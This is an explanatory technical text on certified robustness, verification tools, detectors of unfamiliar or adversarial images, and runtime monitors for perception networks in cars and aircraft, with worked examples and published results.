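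Sun and colleagues' results imply that logit pairing can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the images a camera takes. It lowers accuracy by 7.6 points on clean images and raises it by 27.8 points on images with severe noise. If 30% of a warehouse camera's images have severe noise and the rest are clean, the overall change is $0.7 \times (-7.6) + 0.3 \times 27.8$, a gain of about 3 points. For a car camera with 90% clean images, 5% severe noise and 5% severe fog, logit pairing loses about 7 points and fails at step 4. For the warehouse camera it reaches step 5, but test-time training does better, with a gain of about 8 points.

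## Can a proof of robustness serve as safety evidence?

A test shows how a network behaves only on the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change to an input within its budget. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that the mathematics doesn't depend on intent, so a guarantee against attackers also covers dust on a lens if the dust changes the image by less than the budget.

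Proofs have provided useful evidence about small networks with a few numerical inputs, including some for aircraft. For networks that process camera images, current methods can guarantee robustness only to changes far smaller than those caused by fog or an unfamiliar street.

### Pushing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with a range and calculates the range of values each neuron can then produce. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2a − b), where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. If a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, the smallest output combines the lowest a with the highest b, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. The largest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. The program passes this range to the next layer and repeats the calculation. If the lowest possible score for the right label in the final layer is above the highest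 possible score for every other label, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer.

The range is exact for this neuron, but in the next layer interval arithmetic treats the input ranges as independent. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2a), which lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. Interval arithmetic gives a range from 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 to 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.0. The true result is 2a − (2a − b) = b, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The calculated range is five times as wide as the true one because it allows a to take different values in the two neurons. Its lower end, for example, uses a = 0.9 in the second neuron and a = 1.1 in the first.

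If the network gives the right label whenever this result is above 0.3, it is right for every allowed input, but the interval proof fails because the range it computes is too wide. Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and adds more unnecessary width. In a deep network, the final bounds are often useless unless the developers trained the network to keep them tight.

Better tools describe each neuron's bounds as linear formulas in the inputs, so the two 2a terms cancel. They still have to approximate any ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. When the approximation is too loose, a tool can pick one such ReLU and bound the positive and negative cases separately. This method is called branch and bound, and with enough splitting it ends in a proof or a counterexample. But 50 undecided neurons can produce $2^{50}$ cases, about a million billion. Brau and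 colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them.

Some developers design the network so that the bound is easy to compute. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a change of Euclidean size $r$ in the input can change the list of output scores by at most $r$. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$, so if the top label leads the runner-up by $m$, no change smaller than $m/\sqrt{2}$ can alter the prediction. A lead of 0.7, for example, certifies a radius of about 0.49. The calculation needs only one pass through the network. The main drawback is that the method restricts the network's design, because attention, the central operation of transformers, can amplify small changes without limit. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional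 networks.

### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing doesn't need to analyse the network's arithmetic. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the label with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning label can't change while the Euclidean size of the change to the image is below

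$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

As before, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse bell-curve function. The number $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Programs usually estimate only $p_A$ and assume that all remaining votes go to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $p_A = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

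The proof asks how many votes the winner could lose when the image moves by $\delta$. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The winner loses most if the region where it gets votes has a flat edge at right angles to the movement, and its share then falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, moving the image by 0.5 leaves the winning class with at least 91% of the votes, and moving it by 1.16 leaves at least 50%. Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to estimate the distance to the nearest error. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the underlying network may still misclassify an image much closer to the original, even when the vote over that image's noisy copies is correct.

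Nobody can compute the vote share exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If 99,000 copies get the same label, the program uses a slightly lower share, and the radius falls from 1.163 to about 1.145. The sample size also caps the radius at about 1.9 at this noise level, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

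If the lower bound on the winner's share isn't above one half, the program abstains. A car could use an abstention as a signal to slow down or rely on another sensor. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports how often this happened with Cohen's method:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
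| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

More noise allows larger certificates, but it increased both wrong answers and abstentions. The option to abstain therefore didn't make up for the detail the noise destroyed.

The method also requires a lot of computation. At 100,000 copies per image, processing 30 camera frames a second would take three million passes through the network every second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the time nearly tenfold by using a linear approximation of the network around each image, but an engineer would have to check that approximation before relying on the result. Engineers could instead certify a set of test images before release. Those certificates would apply to the classifier in the car only if it also classified by voting, perhaps over fewer copies.

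Smoothing has the advantage of working with almost any network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) places a diffusion model with 552 million parameters in front of an 87-million-parameter classifier, so that the classifier receives cleaned copies of the input. Attackers have beaten purifiers built from similar parts, but smoothing takes a vote over the classifier's outputs for these copies, and the result of that vote comes with a proof of robustness.

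### How much can developers guarantee today?

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a method proves that no allowed change alters the label. The next table gives recent results from two sources. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe convolutional networks that were specially trained for tight bounds and then checked by a verification program. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters.

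| Test images | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | max-norm 2/255 | verifier | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | max-norm 8/255 | verifier | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | max-norm 1/255 | verifier | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 36/255 | 1-Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 108/255 | 1-Lipschitz | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean 36/255 | 1-Lipschitz | 57.0% | 41.2% |
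| ImageNet | Euclidean 1 | 1-Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% |

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for perturbations bounded in Euclidean distance. Larger networks and extra training images have helped. Hu and colleagues reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, up from 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network.

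Two features of the table matter for accidents, and the first is the certified networks' lower accuracy on clean images. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classifies about 96% of clean images correctly, and the network certified at 8/255 makes roughly ten times as many mistakes on them.

Second, the Euclidean budgets allow little change. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If a disturbance changes all of them equally, a Euclidean budget of 1 permits a change of 1/√150,528 in each, about two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. A guarantee at this radius therefore doesn't cover brightening the whole picture by a single step, though it does cover larger changes to a few pixels, such as one colour value going from black to full brightness. For a small CIFAR-10 picture, a budget of 36/255 also permits a uniform change of about two thirds of a step.

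### What verification tools can handle

Organisers of the yearly verification competition give every tool the same networks and rules, and run the tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool must either prove that a rule holds or find an input that breaks it before time runs out. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

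The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 rules about it, but some of these covered changes to only a single pixel, while others covered changes to the whole image, so the network's size overstates the difficulty. The vision transformers had only about 70,000 parameters, and the winner proved 123 of 200 rules for a budget of 1/255. Results were better for an object detector based on the YOLO design, for which 66 of 72 rules were proved. Its designers had shrunk the network and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels, and the rule required only that at least one predicted box still identify the object.

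Results for road signs were worse. The benchmark uses compact networks whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, and tests each network on three images with per-pixel perturbation budgets from 1 to 15. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems and proved none robust. The remaining nine are unresolved.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for the winner. On the vision transformer benchmark, a lower-placed tool reported proofs for all 200 rules, but its designers had mostly removed images with known counterexamples, so other tools could rarely expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Without such a check, a safety engineer who relies on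 a verifier has to justify trust in the verifier as well as in the network.

### Two aircraft functions

Verification has been most useful for functions with few inputs. For example, the ACAS Xu benchmark contains 45 networks that choose turn advisories for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can write rules for whole ranges of these inputs, so a proof covers every situation within those ranges, not just situations close to a recorded flight.

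The competition checks four rules on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The best tools proved that the rule holds in 139 of them and found counterexamples in the other 47. When researchers first checked these rules, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The aerospace company Collins supplied a second function, which estimates how much longer a component such as a bearing, pump or engine will last. Its networks read sensor measurements over time. Collins wrote three kinds of rule:

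- A change of 5% to 40% in a few measurements must not move the estimate too far.
- The estimate must respond in a consistent direction when certain measurements rise or fall.
- If the inputs lie within given ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range.

Seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. None of these rules refers to an attacker. The first covers changes that a faulty sensor could produce, and the other two describe how the function should behave when everything works.

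The counterexamples are also evidence, because each one gives the engineer an exact input that breaks a rule. The engineer can then check whether the aircraft could ever produce that input, whether the rule was too strict, and whether another part of the system would catch the error.

### Objections to certificates, with and without an attacker

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their paper is about attackers, but most of their objections also apply to accidents.

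Their main point is that a certificate guarantees a stable output, which may be wrong. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label with a 75% vote share, which smoothing would certify on every image. The objection applies equally when there is no attacker. If a network confidently reads a 30 mph sign as 80, a certificate guarantees only that it will still read 80 after small changes to the image. Certified accuracy deals with this problem on test images, because researchers know the correct labels, but a car on the road has no labels to check against.

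An attacked image can receive a certificate, so the certificate doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the input. An image already misclassified because of glare can receive one too. Cullen and colleagues think an operator can rely only on a missing certificate, which marks the input as doubtful. This warning is just as useful when the cause is accidental.

An attacker who can see an image's certified radius knows that changes within it are pointless and can search more efficiently outside it. An engineer who faces only accidental changes, such as those from dirt or weather, can log the radius of every image without this risk.

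Measuring robustness by distance causes problems for both security and safety. An attacker can choose a kind of change that the certificate measures badly, such as a small rotation, which changes many pixel values by large amounts. A stone that knocks a camera slightly out of line can produce the same rotation by accident. Cullen and colleagues also warn that many certified radii are too small to rule out invisible changes. Accidental changes are usually visible, so even more of them fall outside the guarantee.

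However, accidental changes larger than the radius are often harmless. In the earlier flat-boundary example, random noise rarely caused an error, even though it moved the picture much further than the distance to the nearest error. The vote share is therefore a better measure than the radius for random noise, because it shows directly how often the network gives the same label to noisy copies.

The practical objections apply equally to safety. Cullen and colleagues object that researchers rarely compare how much computation different methods need, and that they test on a few standard image datasets which may not resemble the data in a real system. The second objection is probably more serious for accidents, because how often they happen depends on the conditions in which a system runs.

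Their last worry is that the word "guarantee" gives people a false sense of security and leads them to drop other precautions. They accept that an incomplete guarantee still improves security, but expect the misunderstanding to outweigh the benefit. The case for an incomplete guarantee is even weaker for accidents, because the extra mistakes on clean images could outweigh the protection.

### Choosing which changes to cover

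Some of these objections concern the choice of budget, but a larger budget doesn't always resolve them. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours each changed some pixel by as much as 240 of the 255 brightness levels, and the picture still showed a rose hip. A fourth change of the same max-norm size turned it into a picture of something else. A guarantee covering all changes of this size would require the network to classify the fourth picture as a rose hip.

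Some researchers propose measuring a change by how far it moves the image towards training images of other classes, relative to the distance at which the label should change. By this measure, noise, blur and compression can alter the pixels a lot and still count as small changes. So far the researchers have used the measure to test networks with attacks. It defines a more sensible set of changes, but engineers would still need a way to prove that a network withstands all of them.

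Another approach is to describe a physical change with a few numbers and prove a rule over the range of those numbers. Brightness is the simplest case. In the earlier neuron, let a = 1 + t and b = 0.5 + t, where t is the same brightness change for both inputs and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Each input has the same range as before, but the neuron now computes 2(1 + t) − (0.5 + t) = 1.5 + t, so its output lies between 1.4 and 1.6 instead of between 1.2 and 1.8. A method that keeps track of t can therefore prove more about a brightness change than about arbitrary changes of the same size. Plain interval arithmetic can't, because it treats a and b as if they varied independently.

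Rotation and camera movement can also be described with a few numbers, but their effect on each pixel is complicated. The competition includes a benchmark for indoor robots in which the camera moves forwards or turns. The best tools proved 93 of 100 rules and found counterexamples for six. But the movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration of a camera on a moving vehicle.

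For image changes that are hard to write as a formula, researchers can train an image generator and verify it together with the network. One competition benchmark does this for handwritten digits slanted to one side. The best tools solved all 72 problems, proving robustness in 64 and finding counterexamples in the other eight. Robey (2024) devotes a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* to this kind of guarantee.

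An aircraft benchmark applies the idea to a network that steers a plane along a taxiway using camera images. The generator turns the plane's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings into an image, so the verifier has to cover only four inputs. The benchmark's 60 rules require the steering output to stay close to that of a simpler linear model. Most tools proved 59 of them and found a counterexample for the other. The proofs apply only to images the generator can make, so the engineer has to use real photographs to check whether those include conditions such as the taxiway at dusk in the rain.

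None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe covers fog, rain or snow. A simple model of fog blends every pixel with white:

$$x' = (1-s)\,x + s.$$

A verifier could in principle cover all values of $s$ from 0 to 0.3. At $s = 0.3$, a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 rises to 0.44, a change of 61 steps on the 255 scale, whereas the largest max-norm budget in the table of certified accuracies is 8 steps. But real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so the fog model would also need the distance to everything in the picture, and the guarantee would depend on how accurate that model is.

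### Scenes outside the test set

Even with a perfect model of fog, certificates would not cover scenes that nobody has photographed. Each certificate covers only a small region around one image, and an image of a new street would lie outside all of these regions. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by a typical 0.2 in each colour value are about 11 apart in Euclidean distance, nearly 80 times the common certified radius of 36/255. Certifying more test images would still leave almost all the space between these regions uncovered.

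Certified accuracy supports a statistical conclusion: if a network reaches 66% on a large random sample of test images, it should classify about 66% of new images from the same source both correctly and certifiably. As with any test score, this inference fails when the source changes. A new country's signs, a different camera or an unfamiliar vehicle can lower the score, and the old certificates don't limit how far it falls. In the terms that Sämann and colleagues use for driving networks, certificates address the insufficiency of robustness but not that of generalisation.

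Networks with few inputs can avoid this problem, because engineers can prove a rule over the whole operating range. One set of competition problems concerns controllers whose state is two to six numbers. The rules require a safety condition to hold in every state within fixed limits, and once it holds, to keep holding as the system moves. The best tools settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Each proof covers every state within those limits, but it still relies on the equations or network used to describe how the system moves.

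## Can detectors of hostile inputs also catch unfamiliar ones?

Certificates don't cover a street that nobody has photographed, but a detector might warn the car that the street is unfamiliar so that it can drive more cautiously. A detector leaves the network unchanged, scores how unusual each input is, and rejects any input whose score passes a threshold. Security researchers built detectors to reject adversarial examples, while safety engineers want to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data.

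One detector can catch both hostile and unfamiliar inputs, but it may miss many unfamiliar ones if its developers tuned it only on attacks. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of error, so monitors recently tested for cars and aircraft either miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Low confidence is the simplest warning sign of an unfamiliar input, but a network can be very confident about an input far from all its training data. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs with a flat boundary. Its confidence rises with distance from the boundary, so if a picture of a lorry falls far from the boundary on the cat side, the classifier labels it a cat with high confidence.

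Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input lies from each class instead. They used the network's features, the values that its inner layers compute, because these describe an image's content better than raw pixels do. For each class $c$, they averaged the features of the training images to get a centre $\mu_c$. They also computed a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which describes how widely the features spread around the centres and in which directions. For an input with features $f(x)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

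$$D(x) = \min_c\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

For example, take a class centred at (0, 0) with two independent features whose variances are 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the centre, which is common, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away. If both features follow bell curves, a threshold of 6 on the squared distance accepts about 95% of the class and rejects (0, 2).

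Lee and colleagues added two refinements. They combined the distances from several layers, with weights fitted on examples of normal and abnormal images. They also changed every pixel's value slightly to bring the image's features closer to the nearest class, using the fast gradient sign method with the opposite aim. For a CIFAR-10 network, the two refinements together raised the share of house-number pictures the detector caught from 54.5% to 96.4%, while it accepted 95% of normal images.

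They tuned one version of the detector on unfamiliar images and another on single-step attacks. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images each version caught with a ResNet, while again accepting 95% of normal images.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Confidence alone | Tuned on unfamiliar images | Tuned on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 32.5 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
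| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 44.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 45.4 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 20.4 | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 18.8 | 90.9 | 56.6 |

The results for tuning on unfamiliar images are optimistic because the tuning images came from the same collection as the test images, and engineers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs a system will receive. Tuning on attacks tests more directly whether a security tool catches unfamiliar inputs. The detector tuned this way always outperformed confidence alone, but it missed more than half of the house-number images when the network had been trained on CIFAR-100.

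The results also depend on the network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested a simpler version of the detector, without the two refinements, on 44 ImageNet networks. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it let through an average of 42.5% of unfamiliar ones. Scaling each image's feature vector to unit length reduced the average to 34.9%, but the rate still ranged from 17.7% to 52.5% across networks.

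This correction matters for accidents because the original method tends to accept images with small feature values, including all-black or single-colour ones, which a blocked or broken camera could produce. With one network, the original detector failed 10 of 17 tests on simple artificial images, and the corrected one passed all 17.

### Measuring uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, based a detector on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. They kept dropout on after training and ran each image through the network 50 times. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the list of label probabilities from run $i$ of $T$, the uncertainty is

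$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|\hat{y}_i\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big\|^2.$$

Suppose every run gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. Both terms are then 0.82, and the uncertainty is zero. If half the runs instead give "cat" 10% and "dog" 90%, the average is 50% for each label. The first term stays at 0.82 but the second falls to 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.32. This uncertainty measures disagreement between runs, so it is also zero if every run gives 50% to each label.

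Feinman and colleagues combined this score with an estimate of how densely the training images of the predicted class cluster around the input's features. They reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal input a more suspicious score than a random normal one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50%. Theirs reached 92.6% on handwritten digits, 90.2% on house numbers and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

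They counted images with random noise as normal because noise isn't an attack. A safety monitor may need to treat these images as abnormal. On pictures of house numbers, noise cut the network's accuracy from 92.2% to 79.2%, so a useful safety monitor would have flagged many of the noisy images.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors, including the density and dropout methods of Feinman and colleagues. In most cases they altered the image to fool the classifier while also keeping the detector's score below its threshold. An attacker can use gradients to pursue both goals at once.

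The dropout detector was the hardest to evade. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner then searched for image changes that gave the same wrong label whichever units dropout switched off, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as before, but people still couldn't see them.

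Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The density method failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of attacked images looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of theirs. Another detector worked on handwritten digits only because the dataset was prepared with border pixels that are almost always exactly zero, and attacks usually changed them. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the method found no difference between normal and attacked images.

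Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a detector accepts a clean image $x$ with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. Someone could then build a classifier that is right on every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
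2. If it rejects the image, search within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for one that it accepts, and return that label.

There is always an image for the search to find, because the clean image $x$ is within the search range. Any image it finds lies at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so if the detector accepts that image, its label is right. The same reasoning shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

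The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument can still be used to identify implausible claims. Tramèr calculated that Lee and colleagues' results implied at least 81% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 20/255. Such a detector could be turned into a slow classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, where the best known classifier reached 59%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a similar leap. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. Tramèr accepts that extra computation might allow such a leap, but thinks it more likely that the claims were wrong.

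### Inputs that nobody chose to evade the detector

As with classifiers, a successful tailored attack is weak evidence of how often a detector will miss accidental inputs such as fog. Tramèr's proof also concerns the worst case, and a detector that fails in that case may still catch nearly all the unfamiliar scenes a camera records. The attacks that weren't aimed at the detector are closer to accidental inputs, although the attacker still chose them to fool the classifier.

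The digit borders are a more serious warning for safety, because a detector may learn a side effect of one attack on one dataset and then miss unfamiliar images that lack it. The CIFAR-100 results of Lee and colleagues show a similar dependence on the examples used for tuning. Engineers should therefore test a detector on several kinds of unfamiliar input that were not used to design it.

### Runtime monitors for landing and driving

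In safety engineering, a runtime monitor is a detector that runs alongside a network in use. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, list 16 such monitors and the events each one detects. They list only one, a traffic-sign monitor that combines several checks, as detecting both out-of-distribution inputs and attacks. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the flow of data, delays and the network's outputs.

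Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how well several monitors work together in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They used 2,212 synthetic images to test a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended limits. Another checked whether the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges were in the usual range. The last compared values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections. All figures below are percentages of the whole test set.

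| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Values inside the network | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors but also rejected 39% of the images the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this rejection rate too high for a safety-critical system.

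Their tests on corrupted images show that an unfamiliar input and a wrong output are different things. Under the mildest Gaussian noise, the network still located the runway correctly in 68.1% of images, yet the image-properties monitor rejected 99.8% of all images. In the densest fog, the monitor missed errors in only 1.2% of images, but it did so by rejecting nearly everything, including about 94% of the correct results. Under medium-strength frosted-glass blur, it accepted too many wrong results: the network was wrong in 38.6% of all images, and the monitor caught errors in only 6.0% of all images.

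The monitor of internal values raised fewer false alarms but caught few errors on corrupted images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor caught errors in only 4.7%. Dario and colleagues suggest that disturbances that affect the network also affect a monitor that depends on it. They still assign adversarial examples to this kind of monitor because an attacked image can look normal.

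Driving monitors face a similar problem. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a network that finds road users in scans from lidar, a laser sensor. They counted a frame as faulty if the network missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames were faulty. Their monitor summarises the values in the network's inner layers and looks for patterns over four successive frames. Its false alarms rise steeply as it catches more faults:

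| Faulty frames caught | Good frames that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

Yatbaz and colleagues also tried measuring unfamiliarity alone, using the distance from a frame's features to those of the 50 most similar fault-free training frames. This gave an AUROC of 61.7%, compared with 70.4% for the monitor trained to predict misses. Using low confidence as the warning signal gave 43.6%, worse than guessing, probably because faulty frames tend to contain more objects and therefore at least one that the network detects with high confidence. They recommend their monitor only as an additional signal that takes little compute, not as a safeguard on its own.

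### What a false alarm costs

A false-alarm rate that looks low on a benchmark can be too high for use on the road. A monitor that checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal frames raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. The usual benchmark threshold, which rejects 5% of normal inputs, would produce one every two seconds. Reducing this to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%.

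When faults are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is faulty, and the monitor catches 95% of faulty frames but also raises false alarms on 1% of good ones. In an hour it checks 36,000 frames and raises about 34 correct alarms and 360 false ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If errors in successive frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur at about one frame in a million, or roughly once in 28 hours. But successive frames look alike, so whatever triggers one false alarm will often trigger the next. Waiting for two more frames also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 6 metres.

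CUSUM, a more flexible method, keeps a running total of evidence that conditions have changed and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies it to networks that predict how other road users will move. Without information about what the change would look like, the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed stable, but its average detection delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 time steps. At ten steps a second, these delays would be about 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, which is too slow for detecting a pedestrian stepping into the road, though acceptable for gathering fog.

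Some systems may not need to check every step. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tests monitors for a model that plans a car's path ten times a second, points out that successive plans overlap by several seconds. Checking less often would reduce the number of false alarms per hour, but the car could act on a bad plan for longer before the monitor detected it.

### What the vehicle does next

Müller and Hein list three general responses to an alarm: ask a human to intervene, move to a safe state, or give no prediction. A car could discard the frame and briefly rely on its last estimate or another sensor. It could also slow down and leave more room, ask the driver to take over, or stop somewhere safe. If an alarm casts doubt on an aircraft's view of the runway, the aircraft can abandon the landing and try again, if it has enough height and fuel.

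The response to an alarm has to suit the information it provides. The lidar monitor indicates that the network has probably missed something, but not what or where, so the car can't steer around it. Discarding the frame wouldn't help either, because the missed road user would still be there. Slowing down would give the network more time to find the object and shorten the braking distance.

The response also has to suit the number of false alarms. Slowing down slightly does little harm, but an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway could cause a crash, and a driver who gets 360 false warnings an hour will soon ignore them. An engineer could set a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping, then measure how often each response occurs on ordinary drives.

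## Do several networks or sensors fail independently?

If a monitor flags a network's output as doubtful, a car can fall back on a second network or another sensor. This works only if the backup hasn't failed on the same scene. Suppose two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in one case in 1,000,000. But if the second network misses 20% of the pedestrians the first one misses, both miss one in 5,000, which is 200 times as many.

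Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, analyse the general case. Let $p$ be the error rate of each network, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p).$$

If each of two networks fails with probability $p = 0.001$, a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures makes joint failures 11 times as common as under independence. The second network gives its full benefit only if the correlation is about as small as the error rate.

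### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before deep learning. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system compares or votes on the results. The Airbus A310, for example, ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs differed too much.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

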